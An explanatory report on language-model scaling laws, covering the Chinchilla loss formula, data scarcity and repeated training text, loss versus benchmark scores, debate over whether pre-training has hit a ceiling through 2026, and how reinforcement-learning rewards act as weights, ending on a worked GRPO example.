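Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation. The table shows the same calculation for two such increases and for Gopher, an earlier model trained with about as much computation as Chinchilla.

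| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the part of the loss that scale can remove. Under this law the loss keeps falling, but each halving takes a hundred times as much computation as the last and lowers the loss by about half as much.

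The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 training runs off a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the published formula less accurate.

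With the new constants, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text. The original and new constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, which is close to the models in the data, but they differ much more on how much further the loss can fall. After the hundredfold increase in compute, the loss is still 0.12 nats above the floor with the original constants and 0.07 with the new ones.

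### What the irreducible loss is

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the average loss of an ideal predictor. But they estimate E by fitting a curve, so it can also include any loss that did not fall with scale in their experiments.

Some of E is real uncertainty, such as whether a writer will continue "Marie Curie was" with "born" or "awarded". But E can also include loss from patterns that none of the tested models had begun to learn. One example is Yudkowsky's list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. An ideal predictor would have almost no loss on the factors, but if none of the tested models can factor large numbers, their loss on the factors is the same at every model size, and the fit counts it as irreducible. The fit also counts the loss on a name as irreducible if the models could predict the name only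 from a passage outside their context window.

E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' results on C4, a collection of web pages, and the fit implies E = 1.87. Part of the difference from 1.69 may be because this fit forced a and b to be equal. How the text is split into tokens matters too, because longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. Some researchers report bits per byte of text instead, which makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare.

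A better training method can also lower a fitted floor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied training on only 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. According to a fitted curve, the loss of a single well-tuned model would approach 3.43 as the model grew. Averaging the predictions of more and more separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the floor to 3.34, and retuning those models for use in a group lowered it to 3.27. These floors are extrapolations, and they are far above E because the text was so limited. Still, someone who had tried only the first method could have mistaken 3.43 for a limit set by the text.

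A floor on the loss does not by itself limit a model's ability. Much of the irreducible loss comes from choices of wording that nobody needs a model to predict, such as whether an author writes "large" or "big". A model that reached the floor could have learned every fact and method that can be learned from the text, and it still couldn't reliably predict those choices.

A model close to the floor can also have many skills left to learn. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by ln 9 / 10,000, or 0.00022 nats. With the original constants, the 700-billion-parameter model in the table is 0.12 nats above the floor, which leaves room for more than 500 such skills.

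### How much text is left?

The formula assumes that every training token is new. With only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even a model with unlimited parameters could not reach a loss below 1.69 + 0.163 = 1.85, where 1.69 is the irreducible loss and 0.163 is due to the limited data. Developers will therefore run out of new text long before they reach the irreducible loss.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that supply, and the 2024 version of their paper gives these figures:

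| Source | Estimated tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| All pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

They judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web. The data requirement in the last row of the scaling table is 140 trillion tokens, so a second hundredfold increase would take most of the usable text.

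Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest known ones had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for some repetition and forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than the formula recommends to make them cheaper to run.

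This forecast covers only public human text, and Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop when that text runs out. They considered text written by models the most promising substitute in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Using private messages would delay the shortage by perhaps a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy. They estimated that there are too few existing images and videos to prevent a shortage.

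### How often can a model reread the same text?

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how well this works. For each model trained on repeated text, they found the amount of new text that would have given the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (equivalent new tokens − unique tokens) / (total training tokens − unique tokens)

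If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, then η is 0.9. In their main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half at about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeats. This comes to four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. An older rule of thumb, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, was that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text.

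Too much repetition causes overfitting, which means the model memorizes the training text and predicts new text less well. In about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's comparisons, the model trained on repeated text ended up with a higher loss than one that had read the same text once. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves reached the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data. Any further computation raised the loss, however it was divided between model size and passes.

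Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, accounted for this by adding a penalty to the formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × (number of repeats) × N / (unique tokens)

so it grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of text. They tested its advice on 500 million unique tokens. The original formula, which treats a repeated token as new, recommended 390 million parameters and 8 passes for one amount of computation, and 700 million parameters and 10 passes for twice as much. The second model had the higher perplexity, 20.4 against 19.0, so doubling the computation had done harm. With a fuller version of the penalty, the recommendation for the larger budget was 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 passes, and perplexity fell to 17.7.

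The number of useful passes therefore depends on model size and the amount of text. In another experiment, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text (*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*). They found that reusing the number of passes that suited an 80-million-parameter model would have raised a 520-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers by 0.85 nats.

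| Experiment | Model size | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, fixed amount of text | 127 million | About 15 |
| Chai and Xiong, fixed amount of text | 2 billion | About 4 |
| Kim and colleagues, 200 million tokens | 150 and 300 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, 200 million tokens | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Wang and Kanamori, medical papers | 520 million | 8 |
| Wang and Kanamori, court decisions | 520 million | 12 |

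Researchers disagree about how the amount of text affects the number of times it can usefully be repeated. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that the number of passes with the lowest loss fell by a factor of 2.1 for every tenfold increase in model size, which fits the table, and by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in text. Chai and Xiong found that models with more text per parameter can tolerate more repetition. They measured the number of passes at which a repeat loses half its value, but the difference in measures may not explain the whole disagreement.

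### Getting more from the same text

Developers can make repetition less harmful with regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. GPT-3 used a setting of 0.1, and many developers have kept it since. Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1.

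Kim and colleagues' best combination of methods, with strong weight decay and groups of models, worked as well as training on about five times as much text. Running a group of models takes more computation than running one, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. They also estimated that pre-training computation grows fourfold each year while web text grows by only 3%, so methods that use more computation to get by with less text may become attractive.

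Weight decay also affects how next-token prediction compares with masked diffusion, which trains a model to restore randomly hidden tokens. Some researchers had found that masked diffusion models do better when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay. The masked model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the masked model's loss fell to 3.48 and the next-token model's to 3.42. The masked model's figure is only an upper bound on its loss, so the next-token model may not be ahead, but most of the apparent weakness of next-token prediction came from too little weight decay.

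Xu and colleagues then borrowed the masking for a next-token model, training it on each text twice, once intact and once with random tokens in the context hidden. This lowered the loss at every model size, and they estimated that it helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

All these experiments used small models and far less text than the largest training sets contain. There is good evidence for the general pattern that a few passes over the same text help and many do harm. Any estimate of how many passes would help a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation from these smaller experiments.

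### Can the formula predict larger models?

Even Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula, and the 700-billion-parameter model in the table has 44 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested such predictions on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The formula described the data well when fitted to all of it, but when it was fitted only to the smaller training runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in computation grew.

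Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, warn about a different problem. Many researchers train all their test models with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. The data then can't separate the effect of model size from that of text. Suppose a and b are both 0.35 and every model has k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. The formula becomes

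L = E + (A + B × k^−0.35) × N^−0.35

and only the sum in brackets affects the loss. With k = 20, the constants A = 400 and B = 1,000 give a sum of 750, and so do A = 500 and B = 715. Both fit the data equally well. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, the sums are 557 and 612, so the two versions disagree by about 10% on how much removable loss is left.

Kricheli and colleagues confirmed the problem by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97% of comparisons, fits to models with widely scattered ratios predicted new results better than fits to models at a few fixed ratios. By their test, 13 of the 24 published sets of experiments they checked had too little variety in their ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so the problem applies less to the formula's original constants than to many later ones.

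The formula also has the wrong form for repeated text. Xu and colleagues found that having less text raises the loss more for larger models, whereas the formula implies the same increase for models of every size. They got a better fit from a formula in which the effects of model size and amount of text interact.

### How a small change in the average hides a large one

The loss in these formulas is an average with equal weight on every token, so it can barely change while an ability changes a lot. Suppose that solving a problem depends on getting 20 particular tokens right, and that such tokens make up 1% of the text. If a model gives each of them a probability of 0.90, it gets all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.90^20). At a probability of 0.97, it succeeds about 54% of the time. The loss on each of these tokens falls by 0.075 nats, which lowers the average over all tokens by only 0.00075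 nats. A developer looking at the average would probably overlook the change.

In Xu and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models, hiding part of the context during training lowered the average loss by only 0.03 nats, from 3.347 to 3.317. The average changed little because large decreases and increases mostly cancelled out, with the loss falling by at least 1 nat on 6.6% of the tokens and rising by at least 1 nat on another 5.4%.

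The model also improved on six of eight ordinary tests, including gains of 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The BoolQ result may overstate the gain in ability, since a small model's score can change substantially just because it becomes more likely to answer "yes".

Text with a long context has the same problem. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* gives the loss, with a short and a long context, on 13 tokens around the point where the character Melquíades reappears. The long context lowers the total loss by 2.9 nats, mostly on a few tokens in or near his name. If a stretch of 10,000 tokens contained only one such phrase and the context made no difference elsewhere, the average loss would fall by about 0.0003 nats per token. A model that had learned to remember characters from earlier chapters would therefore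 have almost the same average loss as one that had not.

### Does a lower loss bring better scores?

Models with a lower loss generally do better on tasks, at least when they are otherwise similar. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of computation to train. The scaling-law formula gives Chinchilla a loss 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, and it scored 67.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

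Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a separate test, but the size of the improvement varied widely, which a single average would not have shown. The loss per byte fell by 3% on mathematics problems and by 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg.

Kim and colleagues found that their models with lower loss did better on three simple tests of science and common sense. Their best group of models scored 9% higher on average than their best model without strong weight decay. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss score about the same on a range of tests.

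In other results, loss and benchmark performance did not always improve together. *NITP*, which also trains the model to predict the next token's internal representation, raised test scores without changing the ordinary loss on new text. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, a 950-million-parameter model had a lower perplexity than a 700-million-parameter one, 19.3 against 20.4, but predicted the text of 19 benchmark tasks slightly worse, at 1.40 bits per byte against 1.38. The same happened in one of their other two comparisons. These reversals are small, and the model with the lowest perplexity was the best on the benchmark tasks each time, so they are a reason to distrust small differences in loss more than large ones.

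Long texts are a clearer exception. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* cites a finding by Levy and colleagues that better perplexity can even be associated with worse reasoning over long texts. It also cites a possible explanation, that the texts used to measure perplexity contain too few connections between distant passages. If so, choosing texts with more such connections could fix the measurement without abandoning prediction loss.

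Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predicted test scores directly from the amount of pre-training computation, without using the loss. They used results from about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained, on six tests. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. As computation increased, this upper limit followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

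Each curve was meant to have 98% of models below it. On four of the six tests, curves fitted to older models came within two percentage points of that target for newer ones. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the curve. Developers had evidently found ways to improve performance on these problems with the same amount of pre-training, so the amount of computation alone does not determine how good a model can become at them. With 10^24 operations, a little less than twice Chinchilla's computation, the estimated limit was 54% on the mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

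Before post-training, the results were less regular, and some base models scored lower than others trained with less computation. Base models were already close to the upper limit on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Pre-training therefore seems to be a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it will use that knowledge, though the models compared also differ in many other ways.

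### Better than people at prediction

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people do worse than even the small early models in the GPT-3 family, both at guessing the next token and on perplexity.

Those models were far less useful than a person for almost any job. One likely reason is that a model can lower its loss by learning exactly how often a comma follows a certain word or a web page continues with a menu, which people rarely need to know. A pharmacist may be much better than a small model at noticing that the dose in a leaflet is wrong, even if the model is much better at guessing the leaflet's wording. The model would predict most of the tokens better, and those tokens determine the average loss because all tokens are weighted equally.

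We should therefore not expect a model to match people in general once its loss reaches the human level. Early models reached a lower loss than people while still reasoning poorly, and later models gained many useful abilities as their loss fell further. To find out whether a model can do a task, someone has to test it on that task.

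## Has scaling pre-training reached a ceiling in practice?

Pre-training has probably not reached a ceiling, although in 2024 and 2025 AI companies found cheaper ways to improve their best models. In 2026 the leading companies seem to have gone back to larger or better pre-training runs. None has published figures showing how much those runs contributed.

### Three claims about scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse:

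1. The scaling law still holds, so the loss on new text keeps falling along the fitted curve as compute increases.
2. Companies keep increasing the compute they use to pre-train their leading models.
3. Each increase still brings enough practical benefit to justify its cost.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord is neutral on the first claim but thinks that adding more chips to pre-training is "running out of steam" as a way to get useful abilities. He also estimates that yearly growth in pre-training compute for frontier models has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold.

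The first claim can be true while the third is false. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each further reduction in the loss takes far more compute than the last, so a company may at some point refuse to pay for it even if the formula is exactly right. Ord points out that on the best-known scaling-law graphs, halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute.

The second claim can be false for reasons mostly unrelated to the other two. A company may not have enough chips for a larger run, or may have found a better use for them.

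### The disappointments of late 2024

Doubts about pre-training spread in late 2024. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) summarized press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with the models from their latest large runs, and noted that others disagreed. A disappointing model is evidence about the third claim but weak evidence about the first, because a model can reach the loss its developers predicted and still be less useful than they hoped.

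In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training "as we know it will end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while the supply of human text does not. According to figures Caputo cites, leading models had used only about 5% of that text, so an overall shortage probably did not cause the disappointments of 2024. But the companies may already have used most of the best text, in which case a larger training run would mainly have added lower-quality web pages.

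### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. According to quotations collected in *GPT 4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that OpenAI was aiming for "another 10x jump" and needed more compute than any one of its clusters could provide. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for the model, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o.

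Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, gave one likely reason in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). He believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* nevertheless argues that GPT-4.5 did as well as past scaling predicted. Its evidence comes from eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so training methods probably changed little, and differences in their test scores should mostly reflect compute. If scores improved with compute at the same rate starting from GPT-4, a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute would score no higher than GPT-4.5 did.

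The result depends on the tenfold increase in compute, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, only about three times its figure for GPT-4 Turbo. If the increase was threefold, GPT-4.5 beat the trend comfortably. But OpenAI also had two years after GPT-4 to improve its data and methods, which should have put GPT-4.5 above the trend anyway. If it only matched the trend, it may have gained less than usual from compute itself.

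The disappointment was probably worse because people expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had used around a hundred times more compute for each full generation of GPT. Scaling trends follow the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase is only half a generation.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods that improve models with relatively little compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training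 compute.

If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute to about a tenth without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with these methods matches the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. It warns that the factor of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks.

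OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time when competitors were already ahead in programming. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI was still increasing its total spending on compute for research and development, which was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

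OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A training run with 10^27 operations, roughly what the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those processors to serve its users and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

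GPT-5 therefore shows that OpenAI's training compute stopped growing for a time, and that at 2025 prices, spending on post-training improved models more than the same spending on pre-training. It is not evidence that the loss had stopped falling with scale.

Epoch AI expected the advantage of post-training to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

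### Gemini 3 and the models of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025), Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind attributed its improvement over Gemini 2.5 to both pre-training and post-training. He called the difference "as big as we've ever seen" and said there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals had access to the results, but his employer sells the model. Better pre-training can mean better data or a better architecture as well as more compute. Kellogg inferred that Gemini 3 was a much larger model, because its high accuracy on factual questions resembled that of large open models.

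OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes it as the company's first entirely new base model in over a year. If that is right, OpenAI had been improving its models mostly by other means, then decided a new base model was worth the expense.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which is also from April 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training the research improved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that larger or better pre-training was a substantial cause of the leap.

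OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company said it had built Astra on its largest training run, with more than 100,000 processors at one site in Texas. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls it the company's first run on that many. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 was therefore probably right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't say how the company divided the compute between them.

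Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model from 2026. For Anthropic's models there are only outsiders' guesses, including Greenblatt's and one in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026). The table compares these guesses with earlier estimates.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, rough estimate |
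| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, rough estimate; others assume ten times GPT-4 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 10^27 | Guess by Greenblatt |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | About 1.3 × 10^27, for pre-training | Guess by Nesov |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Unknown | OpenAI says only that it was its largest run |

As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the model with the largest known training run. Josh You had expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 operations before 2027, so if the guesses about Anthropic's models are right, pre-training recovered faster than he thought.

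### What the capability index can show

Progress on benchmarks did not slow down during this period. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

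This shows that AI progress as a whole didn't stop when OpenAI's largest pre-training runs disappointed. It can't show whether pre-training itself hit a ceiling, because the index measures finished systems. The leading systems all combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning and use extra compute to reason before they answer. If the index rose 15 points in a year, it wouldn't show whether pre-training had contributed 12 of those points or only 3.

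Anthropic's own version of the index has the same problem. Its scores rose by about 15.5 points a year until late 2025. The slope then increased with Mythos Preview, by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3 depending on which earlier model marks the start of the change. Either larger-scale pre-training or a discovery about post-training could explain such a jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* therefore considers the jump more likely to be an outlier than the start of faster progress.

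Benchmarks may also favour the later stages of training. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that a program can check and that companies care enough about to train on. He adds that scores on such tasks are now a weaker guide to other abilities. *Our latest work* gives this some support. It describes a test of six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. All six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

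### Dividing up the credit

Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning from those due to longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with an earlier version of Claude Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote before answering, then read off the score it would get if it wrote as few tokens as the earlier model. He credited any improvement at that length to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning.

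| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On these tests, most of the gain came from using more compute for each answer, up to 30 times as much on MATH. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the same models' gain to longer reasoning. They compared the earlier model with the newer one running without its separate reasoning. Even then, the newer model's answers were about twice as long, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

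The main objection to Ord's division is that the two gains depend on each other. The earlier model could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens until reinforcement learning had trained it to, so some of the 28 points on MATH are also due to training. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to guess which model was the starting point.

More importantly for the question of a ceiling, both models presumably had the same pre-training, so comparing them measures what later stages added to a fixed base model, not what a better base model would have added. Comparing OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.5 has the same limitation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model run with more compute, so differences between their scores should reflect that extra compute rather than pre-training.

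Ord has also suggested how a company should divide its compute. Suppose that each doubling of the compute for pre-training (P), reinforcement learning (R) and use (I) adds a, b and c points to a model's score:

score = constant + a log₂ P + b log₂ R + c log₂ I

An extra dollar spent on pre-training then adds points in proportion to a/P, and the other two stages follow the same rule, with b/R and c/I. A fixed budget is best divided so that these three ratios are equal, which means P, R and I should be in the proportions a : b : c. Ord guesses 3 : 1 : 2, which would give pre-training half the compute. He expects that share to decline as high-quality text runs out.

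This formula shows why the shift towards reinforcement learning in 2025 is poor evidence of a ceiling. Ord guesses that doubling pre-training is worth three times as much as doubling reinforcement learning, and in Epoch AI's example a company spends $200 million on the first and $2 million on the second. With these numbers, an extra dollar adds points in proportion to 3/200 = 0.015 if spent on pre-training and 1/2 = 0.5 if spent on reinforcement learning. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on reinforcement learning, where it adds about 33 times as many points, even though doubling pre-training would still add more than doubling reinforcement learning.

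The formula assumes that the stages contribute independently, which may be wrong. Suppose a weak base model scores 20 points, or 40 after reinforcement learning, while a stronger one scores 30, or 70 after the same training. Going from 20 to 70 is a gain of 50 points. The better base model accounts for 10 of them if we count it before reinforcement learning (20 to 30), but 30 if we count it after (40 to 70). When a better base model makes reinforcement learning more effective, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them, even with all the data.

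### How strong is the case for a ceiling?

The strongest case for a ceiling is about cost. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Companies that trained much larger models gained little from it. GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model, and Transformer reports that experts did not consider Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Suitable text is also getting scarcer. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 will still have enough, but that those of 2028 will have about 4.5 times less than they should.

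Ord concludes that the contribution of scaling to AI progress will fall by roughly half. He expects the slowdown to become noticeable in 2027 or later, because reinforcement learning still had room to grow in 2026, so the steady rise of Epoch AI's index doesn't contradict his forecast. He also argues that the early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute because companies had started from so little. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when running the model. If the newer methods also stop producing gains, companies can't count on them to replace pre-training.

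*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that better algorithms achieve more with each operation. With algorithms improving about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years, even if spending rises no faster than the economy. Ord does not count better algorithms as scaling, so the disagreement is partly about what "scaling" means. But the objection weakens any forecast that progress will slow sharply once companies stop buying more chips.

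The best evidence against a ceiling is that companies used additional chips to train new base models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI then trained a new base model for GPT-5.5 and did its largest training run for Astra. These companies can see their own loss curves and test results, and they would have had little reason to pay for new base models if they had found that pre-training no longer helped. This evidence is good but indirect, because competition and optimism can also lead companies to overspend, and a record training run may owe its size mostly to reinforcement learning.

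Even a ceiling would not show that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was right about the limits of the training objective. Sutskever's argument is about the supply of text, and You's is about the supply of chips. Either shortage could equally limit the scaling of a model trained with different token weights.

A direct test would take two base models, one with ten times the pre-training compute of the other, and give them the same reinforcement learning and the same compute per answer. The difference in their scores would show how much the extra pre-training improved performance, and their pre-training losses would show whether the scaling law had held. The leading companies could run this test at the frontier, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

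## What does training towards a goal add to prediction?

Training towards a goal makes a model much more likely to give answers that people like or that a program can verify. In the open models researchers have studied, it mostly does this by making the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The method is also closer to next-token prediction than it looks, because the reward acts as a weight on text the model wrote itself.

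### How a reward acts as a weight

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer to a question, and a person or a program scores it. Training tries to raise the average score, or reward:

J = Σ P(y) × r(y)

Here P(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, r(y) is the reward for it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Changing the model's parameters changes P(y) but not r(y). The gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of ln P(y), so

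gradient of J = Σ P(y) × r(y) × gradient of ln P(y)

This is an average over answers the model writes, so a developer can estimate it from a small sample. By the chain rule of probability, ln P(y) is the negative of the total next-token loss on answer y. The basic method is therefore next-token training on the model's own answers, with each answer's loss multiplied by its reward.

Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves this gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Developers usually subtract the average reward, which makes the estimate less noisy. Each answer's weight, called the advantage, is then its reward minus the average. A negative advantage makes the model less likely to write that answer again.

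Suppose a model is asked how many 5 mg tablets a patient needs to take 15 mg a day for six days. It writes four answers, and only one is correct. The last column follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, here 0.43.

| Answer | What the model did | Reward | Reward minus average | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
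| 18 | Three tablets a day for six days | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 20 | Three tablets a day, then a wrong multiplication | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Stopped after one day | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 90 | Counted milligrams instead of tablets | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

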